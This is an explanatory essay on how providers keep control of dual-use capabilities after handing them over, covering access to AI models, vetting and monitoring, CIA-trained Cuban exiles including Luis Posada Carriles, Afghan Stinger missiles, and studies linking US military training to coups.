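# Control of dual-use capabilities after they are handed to trained people, covert forces and users of AI models

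## What is handed over, and what control means afterwards

A dual-use capability is a skill, tool or service that serves an approved purpose but can also cause serious harm. States, laboratories and companies regularly hand such capabilities to others. For example, an intelligence service arms a foreign militia, a government laboratory employs microbiologists who work with deadly pathogens, a company sells police forces the means to break into phones, and an AI developer gives selected customers a model that finds flaws in software. The provider is the party that hands over the capability, and the recipient is the person or organisation that gets it. Sanctioned use is use for the purposes the provider approved at the handover. Control after the handover is the provider's remaining power to keep the recipient to sanctioned use, or at least to notice and stop departures from it.

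Locksmith training is an everyday example. The college is the provider, the student who learns to open locks without the key is the recipient, and the sanctioned use is opening doors for people who have a right to go through them. A burglar could use the same skills. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of when language models refuse requests, counts knowledge of how to defeat locks and alarms as dual-use because someone could take it from a helpful answer and use it to do harm in a completely different setting.

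Legal definitions tend to be narrower. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, a summary of the European Union's rules, defines dual-use items as items, including software and technology, with both civil and military uses. This excludes weapons such as shoulder-fired missiles, which have no civil use, but a state that gives one to an ally still worries about which military use will follow. The wider sense in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which covers anything that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, fits such cases better.

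Providers could avoid the problem by handing nothing over, but they seldom want to. A college that taught nobody to open locks, for example, would leave many people locked out of their homes. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) points out that withholding a dual-use AI model likewise forfeits its benefits, so a developer who cannot treat users differently must either release the model to everyone or withhold it from everyone.

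### Three forms of capability

How much control remains depends heavily on what was handed over. The locksmith may well receive a capability in every form. The college teaches her to pick locks, a shop sells her the picks, and a car maker might let her look up key codes on its website.

The lessons leave the student with a skill that nobody can take back. The college can expel her, or a trade body can strike her off its register, but she will still know how to open the door. She can also teach others, though slowly. The provider keeps some hold over her because she has a livelihood and a reputation, and courts can reach her as long as she stays in the country. European export law tries to control know-how as well as goods. According to EUR-Lex, it requires authorisation for technical assistance with items intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it counts researchers who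 personally carry controlled items abroad as exporters.

She can resell the picks, but a provider who supplied forty objects can at least ask to see all forty. That check doesn't work for files, because a recipient who passes on a copy still has the original. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, for example, copied centrifuge designs. Files differ in how long they stay dangerous. A zero-day exploit, code that uses a software flaw the maker has not yet fixed, loses most of its value once the maker issues a fix and people install it. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, do not expire in this way, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk after a release of weights as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. Licence terms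 do not help much either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's models, which the licence explicitly forbade.

The key-code website is a hosted service. The car maker runs it and can log the locksmith's requests and close her account. For AI models, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do: monitor usage, limit its rate, spot anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. A developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. The same model can be hosted or handed over, because it is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. *Structured access* (2022) bases its approach on this fact, and compares letting people use a model without giving them the file to issuing a keycard for certain rooms of a building.

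Hosting has a limit, though. Closing an account stops future requests, but the customer keeps any exploit the model has already written for him and any skill it has taught him.

### Five ways control fails

A recipient defects when they start serving someone else, or their own ends, against the provider's wishes. For example, a locksmith might join a gang of burglars or rob a client on her own.

Diversion means passing a tool, design or account to someone the provider never approved, as when an approved user lends a friend her login for the key codes. Insiders, people whose authorised access lets them misuse or divert a capability, are best placed to do this. The clearest record comes from nuclear materials. Bunn and Sagan report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders committed or helped with every theft whose circumstances are known. They see every reason to think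 the same of the remaining cases, in which material vanished without anyone noticing.

A recipient may also use a skill after the relationship ends. When the locksmith retires or is laid off, she keeps her skill but loses her salary, her supervision and most of her incentives to behave well. This case can be hard to distinguish from defection. A former soldier who sells his training may believe he is free to practise his trade, while his old commanders call him a traitor.

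An impostor is a recipient who obtained the capability under a false identity or purpose, like the burglar who enrols at the college. He never changes sides, so there is no moment of betrayal to detect.

Provider and recipient can also disagree in good faith about what the approval covered. For example, a locksmith may think that opening a tenant's flat at the landlord's request is an ordinary job, while the college that trained her thinks it an abuse. The Nobel Prize organisation's *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016), an account of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström's contract theory, explains why better drafting will not eliminate such disputes. People cannot write down in advance what each side should do in every eventuality, so a contract must settle who has the right to decide when they disagree. For capabilities, the form of the handover therefore matters more than the wording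 of the agreement. Whoever can switch off a hosted service has the final say over its use, but with a skill or a copied file the recipient has the final say, even if the agreement gives it to the provider.

### What the provider cannot see

Economists study reliance of this kind as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal depends on the choices of an agent who knows things the principal does not. Here the provider is the principal and the recipient is the agent. Kenneth Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1984) divides the problem into hidden action and hidden information.

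With hidden action, the principal can neither watch what the agent does nor work it out from the results, because chance also affects the results. If silver disappears from a house and the door shows no damage, a trained locksmith may have taken it, or the owner may have left the back door open.

Hidden information is whatever the agent knows and the principal does not. For dangerous capabilities, the most important kind is hidden type, meaning what kind of person the recipient is. Arrow gives the example of an insurance company that charges everyone the same premium because it cannot tell customers apart. High-risk customers then buy more cover and low-risk customers buy less. An offer of dangerous training could similarly attract a disproportionate number of people who plan to misuse it, since they may want it more than most people do.

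Vetting is the measure aimed at hidden type, and consists of checks on identity, background and purpose before the handover. Banks developed a version called "know your customer", which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes as verifying clients' identity and intent before giving them access to something sensitive. Identity is much easier to verify than intent. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), sellers of AI chips mostly collect documents to make sure that a buyer is not a shell or front company. The stronger checks it proposes include a declaration of intended use and a promise of no military use, but a dishonest buyer can sign both. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that AI models refuse borderline requests until the user has been verified, for instance with a biosafety certificate, arguing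 that developers now lack trustworthy information about who is asking and why. A certificate is fairly good evidence of who the user is, but weaker evidence of why they are asking.

Pay and penalties address hidden action by changing what the recipient wants to do. A purely self-interested recipient will hold back if *p* × *F* is larger than *G*, where *G* is the gain from misuse, *p* the chance of getting caught and *F* the loss from getting caught, including the job. If misuse brings in $100,000 and the provider catches one case in twenty, *F* has to exceed $2 million. Few employees have that much money to lose, so prison and disgrace must make up the difference. Conscience also prevents a lot of misuse. Arrow conceded that monetary models leave it out, and that professional responsibility depends in good measure on ethics learned during training, backed by formal punishment and reputation.

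End-use monitoring means checking who uses a capability, and how, after it is handed over. This monitoring raises *p*. It takes little effort when every request passes through the provider's own computers, but a great deal when it means following a person around.

Technical limits work despite both kinds of ignorance. A model that refuses certain requests refuses them from everybody, so its developer need not know who is honest. Honest users lose something too, and the usual response is to offer more than one version. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests that AI developers block requests for working exploits from most users but allow them from a group of trusted researchers, whom the developer authenticates and then monitors, partly in case somebody steals their credentials. Giving vetted users of an AI model fewer refusals, or a more capable model, than the public gets is called trusted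 access. In a similar commercial example from Arrow, a utility that cannot tell large customers from small ones does best by deliberately selling the small ones less than would be efficient, so that the large ones have no reason to pose as small. Trusted access likewise inconveniences honest people so that dishonest ones gain less by posing as them, though a patient, well-funded impostor may be willing to put up with the inconvenience.

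Revocation means taking a capability back or switching it off after the handover. It can limit the damage only once the provider has discovered misuse some other way, because revocation itself does not reveal the recipient's type or actions. Its value therefore depends on how quickly misuse is discovered and whether the capability can still be revoked by then.

### Two invented calculations

The numbers in both of these examples are made up, to show how the arithmetic behaves.

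If a provider has 1,000 recipients, each with an independent 0.1% chance of misusing the capability in a given year, the chance of at least one case that year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If better pay and supervision halved each recipient's risk, the chance of at least one case would fall only to about 39%. To bring it down to 5%, the provider would have to cut the individual risk roughly twentyfold. Individual risk tends to be low in real security organisations too. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, told Stanford News (2017) that insider threats are classic "low-probability, high-consequence events", because most members are loyal.

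That calculation depends heavily on the recipients' risks being independent. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes linked failures with a common outside cause from cascading failures, in which one failure brings on the next. With a common cause, such as the provider stopping payment, either all the recipients turn at once or none do. If each recipient's risk is still 0.1%, the chance of any misuse in a year drops from 63% to 0.1%, but a bad year brings 1,000 cases. The average stays at one case a year. Cascades are worse, because the chance of a first case stays at 63% and whoever turns first may recruit others.

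Adding people can also raise the risk that each one poses. Bunn warned in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that pressure to hire guards quickly may weaken background checks and so let an attacker into the guard force. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a force whose risk of infiltration grows as recruits exceed the capacity to supervise them. Security improved at first but fell before reaching the target, which prompted more hiring. He assumed the link between size and infiltration, so the simulation shows what would follow from such a link but isn't evidence that one exists.

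Bunn also saw an advantage in a larger force, because it can apply a two-person rule, under which nobody handles the dangerous thing alone. If the 1,000 recipients work in 500 fixed pairs and misuse requires both members, the yearly chance of at least one case drops from 63% to about 0.05%, again assuming independence. If a corrupt member can persuade an honest partner one time in ten, the chance rises to about 10%. The rule also needs something that two people can jointly guard, such as a vault or a login, so it doesn't work for a skill, which each person can use alone.

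In the other example, a screen vets 10,000 applicants, 10 of whom are hostile. It catches 90% of the hostile applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones. It therefore stops nine hostile applicants, lets one in, and keeps out about 500 honest people (5% of 9,990). Fewer than one in fifty of the people it rejects are hostile.

Such a screen would be very good by real standards. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie-detector tests for the American government, worked through a similar case with 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and assumed a more accurate test than the research supported.

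| Screen | Hostile people caught | Hostile people who pass | Honest people who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 9 | 1 | about 500 |
| Polygraph, sensitive setting | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Polygraph, strict setting | 2 | 8 | 39 |

Moving the polygraph's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In medicine, an imperfect screening test is followed by a more accurate one, but the National Research Council pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up. It acknowledged that the polygraph may deter some bad applicants and prompt some confessions, as long as people believe it works.

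Screening before a handover also cannot identify honest people who will turn later. Combining the two invented examples shows how many there might be. The screen admits about 9,490 honest people, and if each has a 0.1% chance of turning in a given year, the provider should expect nine or ten cases a year. A perfect screen would have kept out the one impostor but would not have prevented these cases.

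## Covert forces of the CIA: Cuban exiles and the Afghan missiles

Fidel Castro took power in Cuba in 1959, and many of his opponents fled to the United States. In 1960 President Eisenhower approved a CIA plan to recruit some of these exiles, train them as soldiers and send them back to overthrow Castro. The government used exiles so that it could deny any part in the operation. According to the National Security Archive (2026), a research institute that publishes declassified records, the plan was to replace Castro's government "in such a manner as to avoid any appearance of U.S. intervention".

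The CIA trained the exiles at a base in Guatemala, where Cuban spies reported night parachute drills and live-ammunition exercises. The budget grew from $4.4 million to $45 million. In April 1961 about 1,500 exiles set out to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, and the invasion collapsed when they ran out of ammunition. CBS News reports that more than 100 died and about 1,200 were captured and held for about 20 months.

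Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's Inspector General, concluded that the agency had no evidence that Cubans would join the invaders in significant numbers. He called plausible denial "a pathetic illusion" because the press had reported the preparations. Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, studied how British policymakers controlled their secret service. Both men worried mainly about the government's control over the CIA. The trained exiles were a separate problem because they still wanted to overthrow Castro.

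The CIA kept some of the exiles on for infiltration and sabotage, but wound this work down during the 1960s. Some later found other secret work. In June 1972 police caught five burglars in the Democratic Party's offices at the Watergate building. Four of them came from Miami's anti-Castro circles and had been recruited by E. Howard Hunt, a retired CIA officer who had worked on the Bay of Pigs invasion. Several said afterwards that they had believed they were working for the government again, so they may not have seen themselves as turning against anyone.

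### Luis Posada Carriles, trainee and informant

The best-documented trainee is Luis Posada Carriles. Warren (1976), the head of the CIA's Latin America Division, summarizes his career in *Background Information on Cubana Airlines Bombing*. Posada reached the United States in February 1961, joined the invasion force and trained in Guatemala, where he probably learned the basics of demolition, but his ship never landed. He served in the US Army at Fort Benning, Georgia, from March 1963 to March 1964, finishing as a second lieutenant commanding a weapons platoon. Warren thought it very likely that the Army trained him further in demolitions. When the CIA hired him as an instructor in Florida in March 1965, his file already listed him as a "demolitions expert".

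Posada also informed on other exiles, sometimes while building bombs for them. According to a CIA cable from July 1965, he reported finishing two ten-pound limpet mines, bombs that attach to a ship's hull (National Security Archive, 2009). The exile leader Jorge Mas Canosa wanted them for an attack on Soviet and Cuban ships in the Mexican port of Veracruz. The CIA told Posada to disengage. Two months later, a CIA personnel record described him as "very reliable, and security conscious" and recommended him for a civilian post in Cuba after Castro's fall. In 1966 his handler, Grover Lythcott, wrote that Posada was "not a typical 'boom and bang' type of individual".

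The CIA seems to have treated Posada's openness about his activities as a sign of good judgement, although it had other evidence about him. According to the National Security Archive's *Luis Posada Carriles* (2005), US customs agents made him and his fellow plotters surrender napalm and more than 100 pounds of plastic explosive in 1965, which they had collected for a coup in Guatemala. The CIA was relying heavily on Posada to report his own activities, which would work only as long as he chose to do so.

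The relationship ended in stages. The CIA dismissed Posada in July 1967, and the next month he moved to Caracas and joined the Venezuelan security service. According to his Los Angeles Times obituary (2018), the agency worried that he had taken CIA explosives with him. It still resumed contact that October. Warren dates the formal end to June 1974, when Posada lost his Venezuelan post. But State Department officials Saunders and Shlaudeman, in *Allegations of U.S. Involvement in Cubana Airliner Crash*, a memorandum to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, wrote that he signed a termination agreement in February 1976. He last contacted the CIA on 22 June 1976 to ask for help with visas for himself and his wife, and the agency refused. By then he ran a private security firm in Caracas, and the CIA no longer paid or supervised him, though he still knew how to make bombs.

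### The bombing of Flight 455

On 6 October 1976 bombs destroyed Cubana Flight 455 shortly after it left Barbados, killing all 73 people on board. *Barbados, 50 años después* (Cubaperiodistas, 2026), from the Cuban journalists' union, lists 57 Cubans, 11 Guyanese and five North Koreans, including the 24 members of a Cuban fencing team. Police in Trinidad arrested two Venezuelans, Hernán Ricardo and Freddy Lugo, who both worked for Posada's firm and had left the plane in Barbados. According to the National Security Archive (2016), Ricardo told the police that he had been paid $16,000 to sabotage the plane and Lugo $8,000.

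The CIA told the State Department that it had never had contact with either man, but a CIA source reported that Posada may have trained Ricardo in explosives. If he did, he passed the skill to someone the CIA had never selected or vetted, through the same kind of teaching the agency had once paid him to do.

Suspicion fell on Posada within a day of the crash, when an FBI source named him and Orlando Bosch, the leader of CORU, a coalition of militant exile groups. Later that month Saunders and Shlaudeman wrote that Posada "more and more appears to be the person who planned the bombing". A CIA source said that Posada had announced, days before the attack, "We are going to hit a Cuban airliner". A second report described a taped telephone call in which he and Ricardo discussed their part in the attack. The FBI also heard that Posada had attended two planning meetings in Caracas. Venezuelan authorities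 reportedly searched his office and found Ricardo's notes on Cubana flight schedules. The National Security Archive later published the notes.

Most of this is hearsay. For example, the account of the meetings came from an FBI source who had spoken to Ricardo Morales, a Cuban exile in the Venezuelan security service. Another FBI report named Morales himself as one of the planners, so he had a motive to blame others. The office notes are better evidence, but they connect the attack more directly to Hernán Ricardo than to his employer, Posada. The Miami Herald's *Declassified document says Posada Carriles likely planned 1976 bombing of Cuban plane* reported in 2015 that no declassified American document contained an eyewitness account of Posada planning or ordering the bombing.

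Posada always denied it and called the bombing "an abominable deed", according to The New York Times' *Luis Posada Carriles, Who Waged Quest to Oust Castro, Dies at 90* (2018). His lawyer told the Miami Herald that Posada had passed a polygraph, but this is weak evidence because guilty people often pass. The lawyer also said, correctly, that Posada had warned the CIA about plots against airliners.

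Posada gave that warning on 22 June 1976, the same day he asked for the visas. He reported that Bosch's group planned to bomb a Cubana flight from Panama to Havana on 21 June, so his tip arrived a day late. An FBI source later said the group had tried but the bomb had failed. On 9 July another bomb exploded in a suitcase in Jamaica before it was loaded onto a Cubana plane. The Nation's *The Posada File* reports that the June intelligence went to several American agencies, including the aviation regulator, but finds no sign that anyone acted on it or warned Cuba.

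Warren wrote that no part of the American government knew about the October bombing in advance. That may well be true of this flight, since Posada's remark about hitting an airliner reached the CIA only after the crash. But the agency had known for more than three months that exiles were reportedly trying to bomb Cubana's planes. Joseph Leo, the FBI's representative in Caracas, suspected Ricardo and Posada of terrorism, yet granted Ricardo an American visa days before the attack.

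Saunders and Shlaudeman did not know why Posada had volunteered the tip. He might have wanted to stay in the CIA's favour or to test how it would react to attacks on Cuba. They also considered whether he had misread its response, presumably as permission. Someone who has spent years carrying out an agency's wishes could take its silence for consent. The CIA assured them that Posada could not have misread its response, but they cited no other evidence on the point.

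### How the cases ended

A Venezuelan court sentenced Ricardo and Lugo to 20 years each. *El terrorismo ignorado*, an article in the Cuban magazine *Bohemia*, reports that they went free in 1993 under a pardon. It adds that the judges who acquitted Bosch did not use evidence from Barbados because it had arrived late and in English. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that Venezuela held Bosch for 11 years and failed twice to convict him. He returned to the United States, where President George H. W. Bush's administration let him stay in 1990 over the Justice Department's objections.

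A Venezuelan military court acquitted Posada, but he remained in prison to await a civilian trial. In 1985 he escaped dressed as a priest. He went straight to El Salvador and joined the secret operation that Oliver North of the White House staff ran to supply the contra rebels in Nicaragua. The National Security Archive's *The Posada File* (2005) gives his title as "support director". The CIA had formally ended its relationship with him nine years earlier, but he was now working in another covert operation of the American government.

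In 1998 Posada told a reporter that he had organised a series of hotel bombings in Havana that killed an Italian businessman. In 2000 Panama arrested him over a plot to kill Castro with 33 pounds of plastic explosive, and pardoned him four years later. He then slipped into the United States, where prosecutors charged him with lying to immigration officials, partly about the hotel bombings. CBS News' *Cuban Ex-CIA Agent Posada Acquitted In Texas Perjury Case* reported that a Texas jury acquitted him on all 11 counts in 2011. Venezuela wanted to try him on 73 counts of murder, but he never went back, and he died in Florida in 2018.

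Some of the American records are still secret. On the fiftieth anniversary of the bombing, Cuba's president, Miguel Díaz-Canel, demanded that the United States release the CIA's files on it, according to Cubaperiodistas' *Díaz-Canel exige desclasificar archivos de la CIA sobre crimen de Barbados* (2026).

### How many trainees there were

Posada was one of many trainees, though his career makes the training look disastrous. If a dozen of the 1,500 men in the invasion force had later become notorious, they would be less than 1% of the force.

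Both of those numbers are uncertain. The CIA also trained infiltration teams, and the Army trained exiles at Fort Benning, so the total number of trained exiles was probably well above 1,500. The number who turned to violence without any government's approval was also probably larger than the number of famous names. Saunders and Shlaudeman list an association of Bay of Pigs veterans among the members of CORU, and an American government report linked Bosch to groups responsible for 50 bombings. It's unclear how many of the bombers had trained in the CIA's camps. Bosch himself had worked with the agency for less than a year, mostly finding safe houses and food for infiltration teams and helping to plan their operations.

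Even a very low rate of misuse can lead to many deaths. If Posada was guilty and was the only one of the 1,500 to misuse his training between 1961 and 1976, the yearly risk was about 0.004% per person. That is much lower than the 0.1% in the earlier hypothetical calculation, but 73 people died.

### The Stinger missiles

In the 1980s the CIA armed the mujahideen, Afghans fighting the Soviet occupation of their country. From 1986 it gave them Stingers, shoulder-fired missiles that home in on aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Missiles supplied to Afghan rebels come back to haunt U.S* quotes Senator Dennis DeConcini's warning that a guerrilla could use one to turn an American aircraft "into a bright orange inferno". A Stinger should still be easier to control than a skill, because the owner can fire it only once, it deteriorates with age, and the provider can try to buy it back.

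That works best when the provider knows how many missiles it handed over and who has them. Public estimates of the total differ by more than a factor of two. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2001) puts it at about 1,000, of which about 500 remained when the Soviets left in 1989. Other estimates go as high as about 2,300.

The CIA delivered the missiles through Pakistan's intelligence service, which passed them on to the Afghans. According to Slate, the Pakistanis kept some for themselves and sold one model to China, which copied it. Iranian Revolutionary Guards ambushed an Afghan convoy and took several dozen more. A missile specialist at the publisher Jane's told RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, that how many had reached Afghanistan was "anybody's guess".

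The CIA started buying missiles back after the Soviet withdrawal. By July 1993 its agents were losing out to other bidders on the black market, where a Stinger cost more than $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Bidding to Regain Missiles Sent to Afghans* (1993). The agency asked for $55 million, more than five times the previous allocation. Rare Historical Photos, a popular history website, reports that $55 million bought about 300 missiles, or roughly $183,000 each. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, puts the price at $65,000 in the early 1990s, including the middleman's commission, and $120,000 after the September 2001 attacks. At $65,000 each, 300 missiles would have cost less than $20 million, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile unless most purchases came late or much of the money went elsewhere.

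Estimates of the number of missing Stingers also vary. Rare Historical Photos gives about 600 in 1996, which can't be right if only 500 were left in 1989. If the CIA supplied 2,300, 600 would be about a quarter of the total. After 2001, Dawn put the figure at more than 200, and RFE/RL cited about 200. American intelligence thought the Taliban had about 100, which fits those figures because other groups held Stingers too.

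By then, probably few of the missiles that the buy-back had failed to recover were still dangerous. The specialist from Jane's thought that any left from the 1980s were too old to be reliable. Posada's training lasted much longer. Panama arrested him with explosives 39 years after he first entered the camp in Guatemala.

### Research on rebels who turn on their sponsors

Salehyan (2010) studies the general version of this problem in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, treating a government's support for rebels in another country as a principal-agent relationship. By supporting rebels instead of sending its own army, a state avoids some of the burdens of war but loses some control over its foreign policy. He offers preliminary evidence that states delegate war this way, and hypotheses for others to test. The article is therefore more useful for explaining why sponsors lose control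 than for estimating how often they do.

Sponsors sometimes accept less control on purpose. Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl (2021), in *Indirect Governance at War*, distinguish hands-on delegation, which lets a state control the rebels, from hands-off orchestration, which lets it deny involvement and doesn't damage the rebels' standing at home. The Stinger programme looks closer to orchestration. Sending the missiles through Pakistan helped hide the American role, but it also kept the CIA from seeing where they all went.

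Popovic (2017), in *Fragile Proxies*, observes that rebels often "defy orders, desert fighting, or turn guns against their sponsors". He argues that this is more likely when a rebel organisation is less centralised and has fewer fixed roles and rules. Such an organisation has weak leaders, so the commanders below them may not honour the leaders' promises to the sponsor.

The theory fits both CIA cases fairly well. The Afghan resistance consisted of rival factions, and CORU was a loose alliance of exile groups. But these cases are poor tests of the theory because they are well known for what went wrong. A fair test would also include loosely organised groups that stayed loyal and tightly organised ones that did not. Even then, a correlation might not show that loose organisation causes defection. Sponsors choose whom to support, and they may turn to disorganised groups mainly in desperate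 situations, where any partner would be hard to control.

Popovic's explanation also concerns organisations, while Posada was an individual whose sponsor had already let him go. The bombing he allegedly planned was an attack on Cuba, the country the CIA had trained him to fight, and not on the United States. For organisations, though, the argument implies that a regular army, with its ranks and written orders, should be a safer recipient than a guerrilla movement.

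## Foreign military training: coups and the founding of the Zetas

Regular soldiers are easier to supervise than the exiles and guerrillas whom the CIA trained in secret, but they belong to an organisation strong enough to seize the state. When the United States trains another country's officers, it usually does so openly and with their government's consent. The officers are meant to use the training to defend their country under its civilian leaders, preferably in cooperation with American forces. Their own government commands them, but the United States hopes to influence how they use their skills.

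*The Promises and Pitfalls of Foreign Military Training* (Cantin, 2022) cites a count of 2,395,272 people trained by the United States through 34 programmes between 1999 and 2016, more than half of them from Iraq and Afghanistan. According to *Training the Man on Horseback* (War on the Rocks, 2017), American officials set a quota for each country and largely let its government choose the trainees. The officials then vet them under the Leahy Law, which bars aid to military units credibly accused of gross human rights abuses. This vetting checks for past abuses, so it would probably miss an officer with a clean record and political ambitions.

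The United States seems to do little monitoring of foreign officers after it trains them. The Cato Institute's *US Military Training Third World Coup Leaders Again* reports that leaders of US Africa Command, which runs American military operations in most of Africa, say they do not track officers who have finished their courses. A State Department report that Cantin cites counted at least 17 senior foreigners who had attended top American military schools and were later linked by courts or accusers to crimes or human rights abuses. There may be more such cases if nobody tracks most graduates.

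### Training and the yearly risk of a coup

Savage and Caverley (2017), in *When human capital threatens the Capitol*, looked for a link between US training of foreign officers and coups in 189 countries from 1970 to 2009. They focused on International Military Education and Training (IMET), a programme that pays for foreign officers to take American courses and explicitly teaches human rights and civilian control of the army. If such lessons prevent coups, countries whose officers take part should have fewer of them.

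The study measured training by whether a country received any in a given year, how many students it sent that year, how many it sent over five years, and how much the United States spent on them. Some models also included a counterterrorism fellowship that began in 2002. The outcome was whether a military-backed coup attempt occurred in the following year, not counting mere plots or rumours.

A coup attempt followed 5.3% of the country-years with training and 2.7% of those without. The study also reports that 60% of military-backed coups happened in countries that had received training the year before, but together the three percentages imply that countries received training in about 43% of all the years studied, so about 43% of the coups would have followed training even if it had no effect.

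Countries that received training differ from those that didn't in many other ways, so Savage and Caverley adjusted for national income, democracy, civil war, military spending, the time since the last coup and several other factors. Training was still associated with roughly double the risk of a coup attempt. *Europe is training military forces in weak states* (Trinity College Dublin, 2017), their summary for general readers, puts the yearly risk for an average country at 1% without training and 2% with it. If those rates held for a decade, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 10% without training and 18% with it. The link also held among democracies, and training was associated with more successful coups too.

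Other American military aid showed no such link. Its estimated effect was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Why skill differs from money and weapons

Savage and Caverley attribute the difference to what a ruler can do with each kind of aid. Rulers who fear their own army often "coup-proof" it, for example by giving key commands to relatives, creating a second armed force to balance the first, or having several security agencies watch one another. Foreign money and hardware can help pay for these measures. If the United States supplies trucks that the government would otherwise have bought, the ruler can spend the savings on a loyal palace guard.

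A ruler cannot redirect training in this way, because the skill stays with the officers. They learn to communicate securely, handle weapons with discipline and act without waiting for instructions, all of which are useful in a coup. During Iraq's war with Iran, Saddam Hussein accepted large numbers of advanced foreign weapons but refused to send soldiers abroad to learn to use them, because he feared they would come back as a threat.

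An officer's standing may matter even more than his skill. Most coups involve few people and little fighting, and they succeed when the rest of the army decides the plotters will win. An officer with a prestigious foreign education can more easily persuade others to go along, and he may also have classmates he trusts. The officers who seized power in Guinea in 2008 had trained in Germany, and Trinity College Dublin reports that they plotted discreetly in German.

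Training can also make officers harder to punish, because a government with few skilled officers doesn't want to lose them. In Thailand, 52 members of a group led by American-trained officers tried to seize power in 1981. After five weeks in detention and a ceremony of apology, they rejoined the army.

The statistics are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Training was unrelated to coups that the military did not back, as one would expect if training contributes to coups by strengthening officers. But the finding on other military aid is weaker support than it looks, because such aid may have a modest effect even though the estimate is indistinguishable from zero.

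### Captain Sanogo in Mali

Amadou Sanogo, a captain in the Malian army, shows how the mechanism might work. Through IMET he studied English in Texas and intelligence in Arizona, worked with the marines in Virginia and took the US Army's basic course for infantry officers in Georgia. The Malian army then assigned him to teach English at home.

In March 2012 soldiers mutinied, angry at how the government was handling a rebellion in the north. Sanogo took command of the mutineers on his base, overthrew the elected government and fought off a counter-coup. According to War on the Rocks, his popularity as an English teacher helped him take the lead. He wore a US Marine Corps badge without authorization. The anthropologist Bruce Whitehouse thought the badge suggested to other soldiers that Sanogo had "access to distinctive outside sources of power".

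The courses therefore seem to have helped Sanogo mainly by raising his status. They may have affected who led the coup more than whether it happened, because the soldiers had their own grievance and might have found another leader.

The training also cost little given its possible consequences, making up less than 0.5% of American aid to Mali before the coup. American law requires the government to stop IMET when an army overthrows an elected government. That can prevent further training, but Sanogo kept what he had already learned. He gave up his informal power about a year later under heavy pressure at home and abroad, and Malian authorities soon arrested him on charges of kidnapping and murdering military rivals. The Journalist's Resource, a research site for reporters, cites allegations by Human Rights Watch that his soldiers dumped opponents in mass graves.

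In *Security Cooperation Activities*, US Marine Corps major Fleming (2016) compared Mali from 2002 to 2012 with South Vietnam from 1961 to 1963. He argued that military aid without matching help for civilian institutions strengthens an army and threatens its government in a crisis. Both cases ended in coups, so they cannot show how often governments survive the same mix of aid.

Mali had another coup in August 2020, and its leader, Colonel Assimi Goïta, had also trained with Americans. Seymour and McLauchlin (2020), in *Does U.S. military training incubate coups in Africa?*, report that he worked alongside US special forces for years, took part in multinational exercises, attended an 18-day seminar in Florida and studied at a German-American centre. But two of his reported fellow plotters had allegedly been on a course in Moscow until shortly before the coup. With so many countries training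 the same officers, it is hard to say which training mattered, if any did.

### Is training the cause?

Seymour and McLauchlin doubt that American military training is linked to coups. They point out that Savage and Caverley analysed only two of about 34 American programmes. Their own research found no relationship between American training and coups, even in the programmes most similar to IMET. They add that researchers at RAND, a think tank, cast doubt on the link in Africa.

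The null result for all 34 programmes might hide a real effect of longer courses, because many of the programmes train only a handful of soldiers for a few days. The null result for similar programmes is stronger evidence against Savage and Caverley's argument, since officers in those programmes should gain much the same skill and prestige.

Seymour and McLauchlin also think the direction of causation is unclear. Training is meant to improve relations between soldiers and civilians, so it tends to go to countries where those relations are bad, and such countries would have more coups even without it. Savage and Caverley anticipated this objection. A recent coup is among the best predictors of another, but the United States usually cuts training after a coup, and in their data the countries that had gone longest without a coup received more training. This particular bias should make training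 look safer than it is.

Governments may also send the kind of ambitious officer who would lead a coup even without foreign training. Savage and Caverley reply that the United States sets quotas by country rather than choosing the most talented officers from a worldwide pool, so a country with more potential plotters does not get more places. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison between countries, but it does not apply to individual cases such as Sanogo's, because whatever made his superiors choose him for courses abroad might also have made other soldiers follow him.

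Governments' reasons for accepting training also make it harder to isolate the effect of training on coups. Scharpf (2020), in *Why Governments Have Their Troops Trained Abroad*, examined more than 60,700 attendance records from 1946 to 2004 from the School of the Americas, an American military school for Latin Americans. Governments first sent soldiers to show their commitment to the United States, and then sent more only when insurgents attacked. An insurgency can therefore lead to more training and, separately, make the army angry enough to rebel, as in Mali. Savage and Caverley adjusted for civil war and terrorist attacks, but a yes-or-no measure of civil war may not capture how badly a war is going. They concede that their methods do not fully rule out the influence of omitted factors.

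The doubling is a real pattern in the IMET data, but it does not establish the effect of foreign training in general. Savage, one of its discoverers, has since stressed, in the collection that Cantin edited, that the effect probably depends on what the course teaches, the type of government and local politics.

### What the courses taught

Scharpf and Savage (2025), in *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization*, tested the first of these. Using records of 22,000 course attendances at the School of the Americas, they separated courses in counterinsurgency, which prepare soldiers to fight rebels at home, from courses in conventional warfare against another army. They also considered how soldiers can influence a government without overthrowing it.

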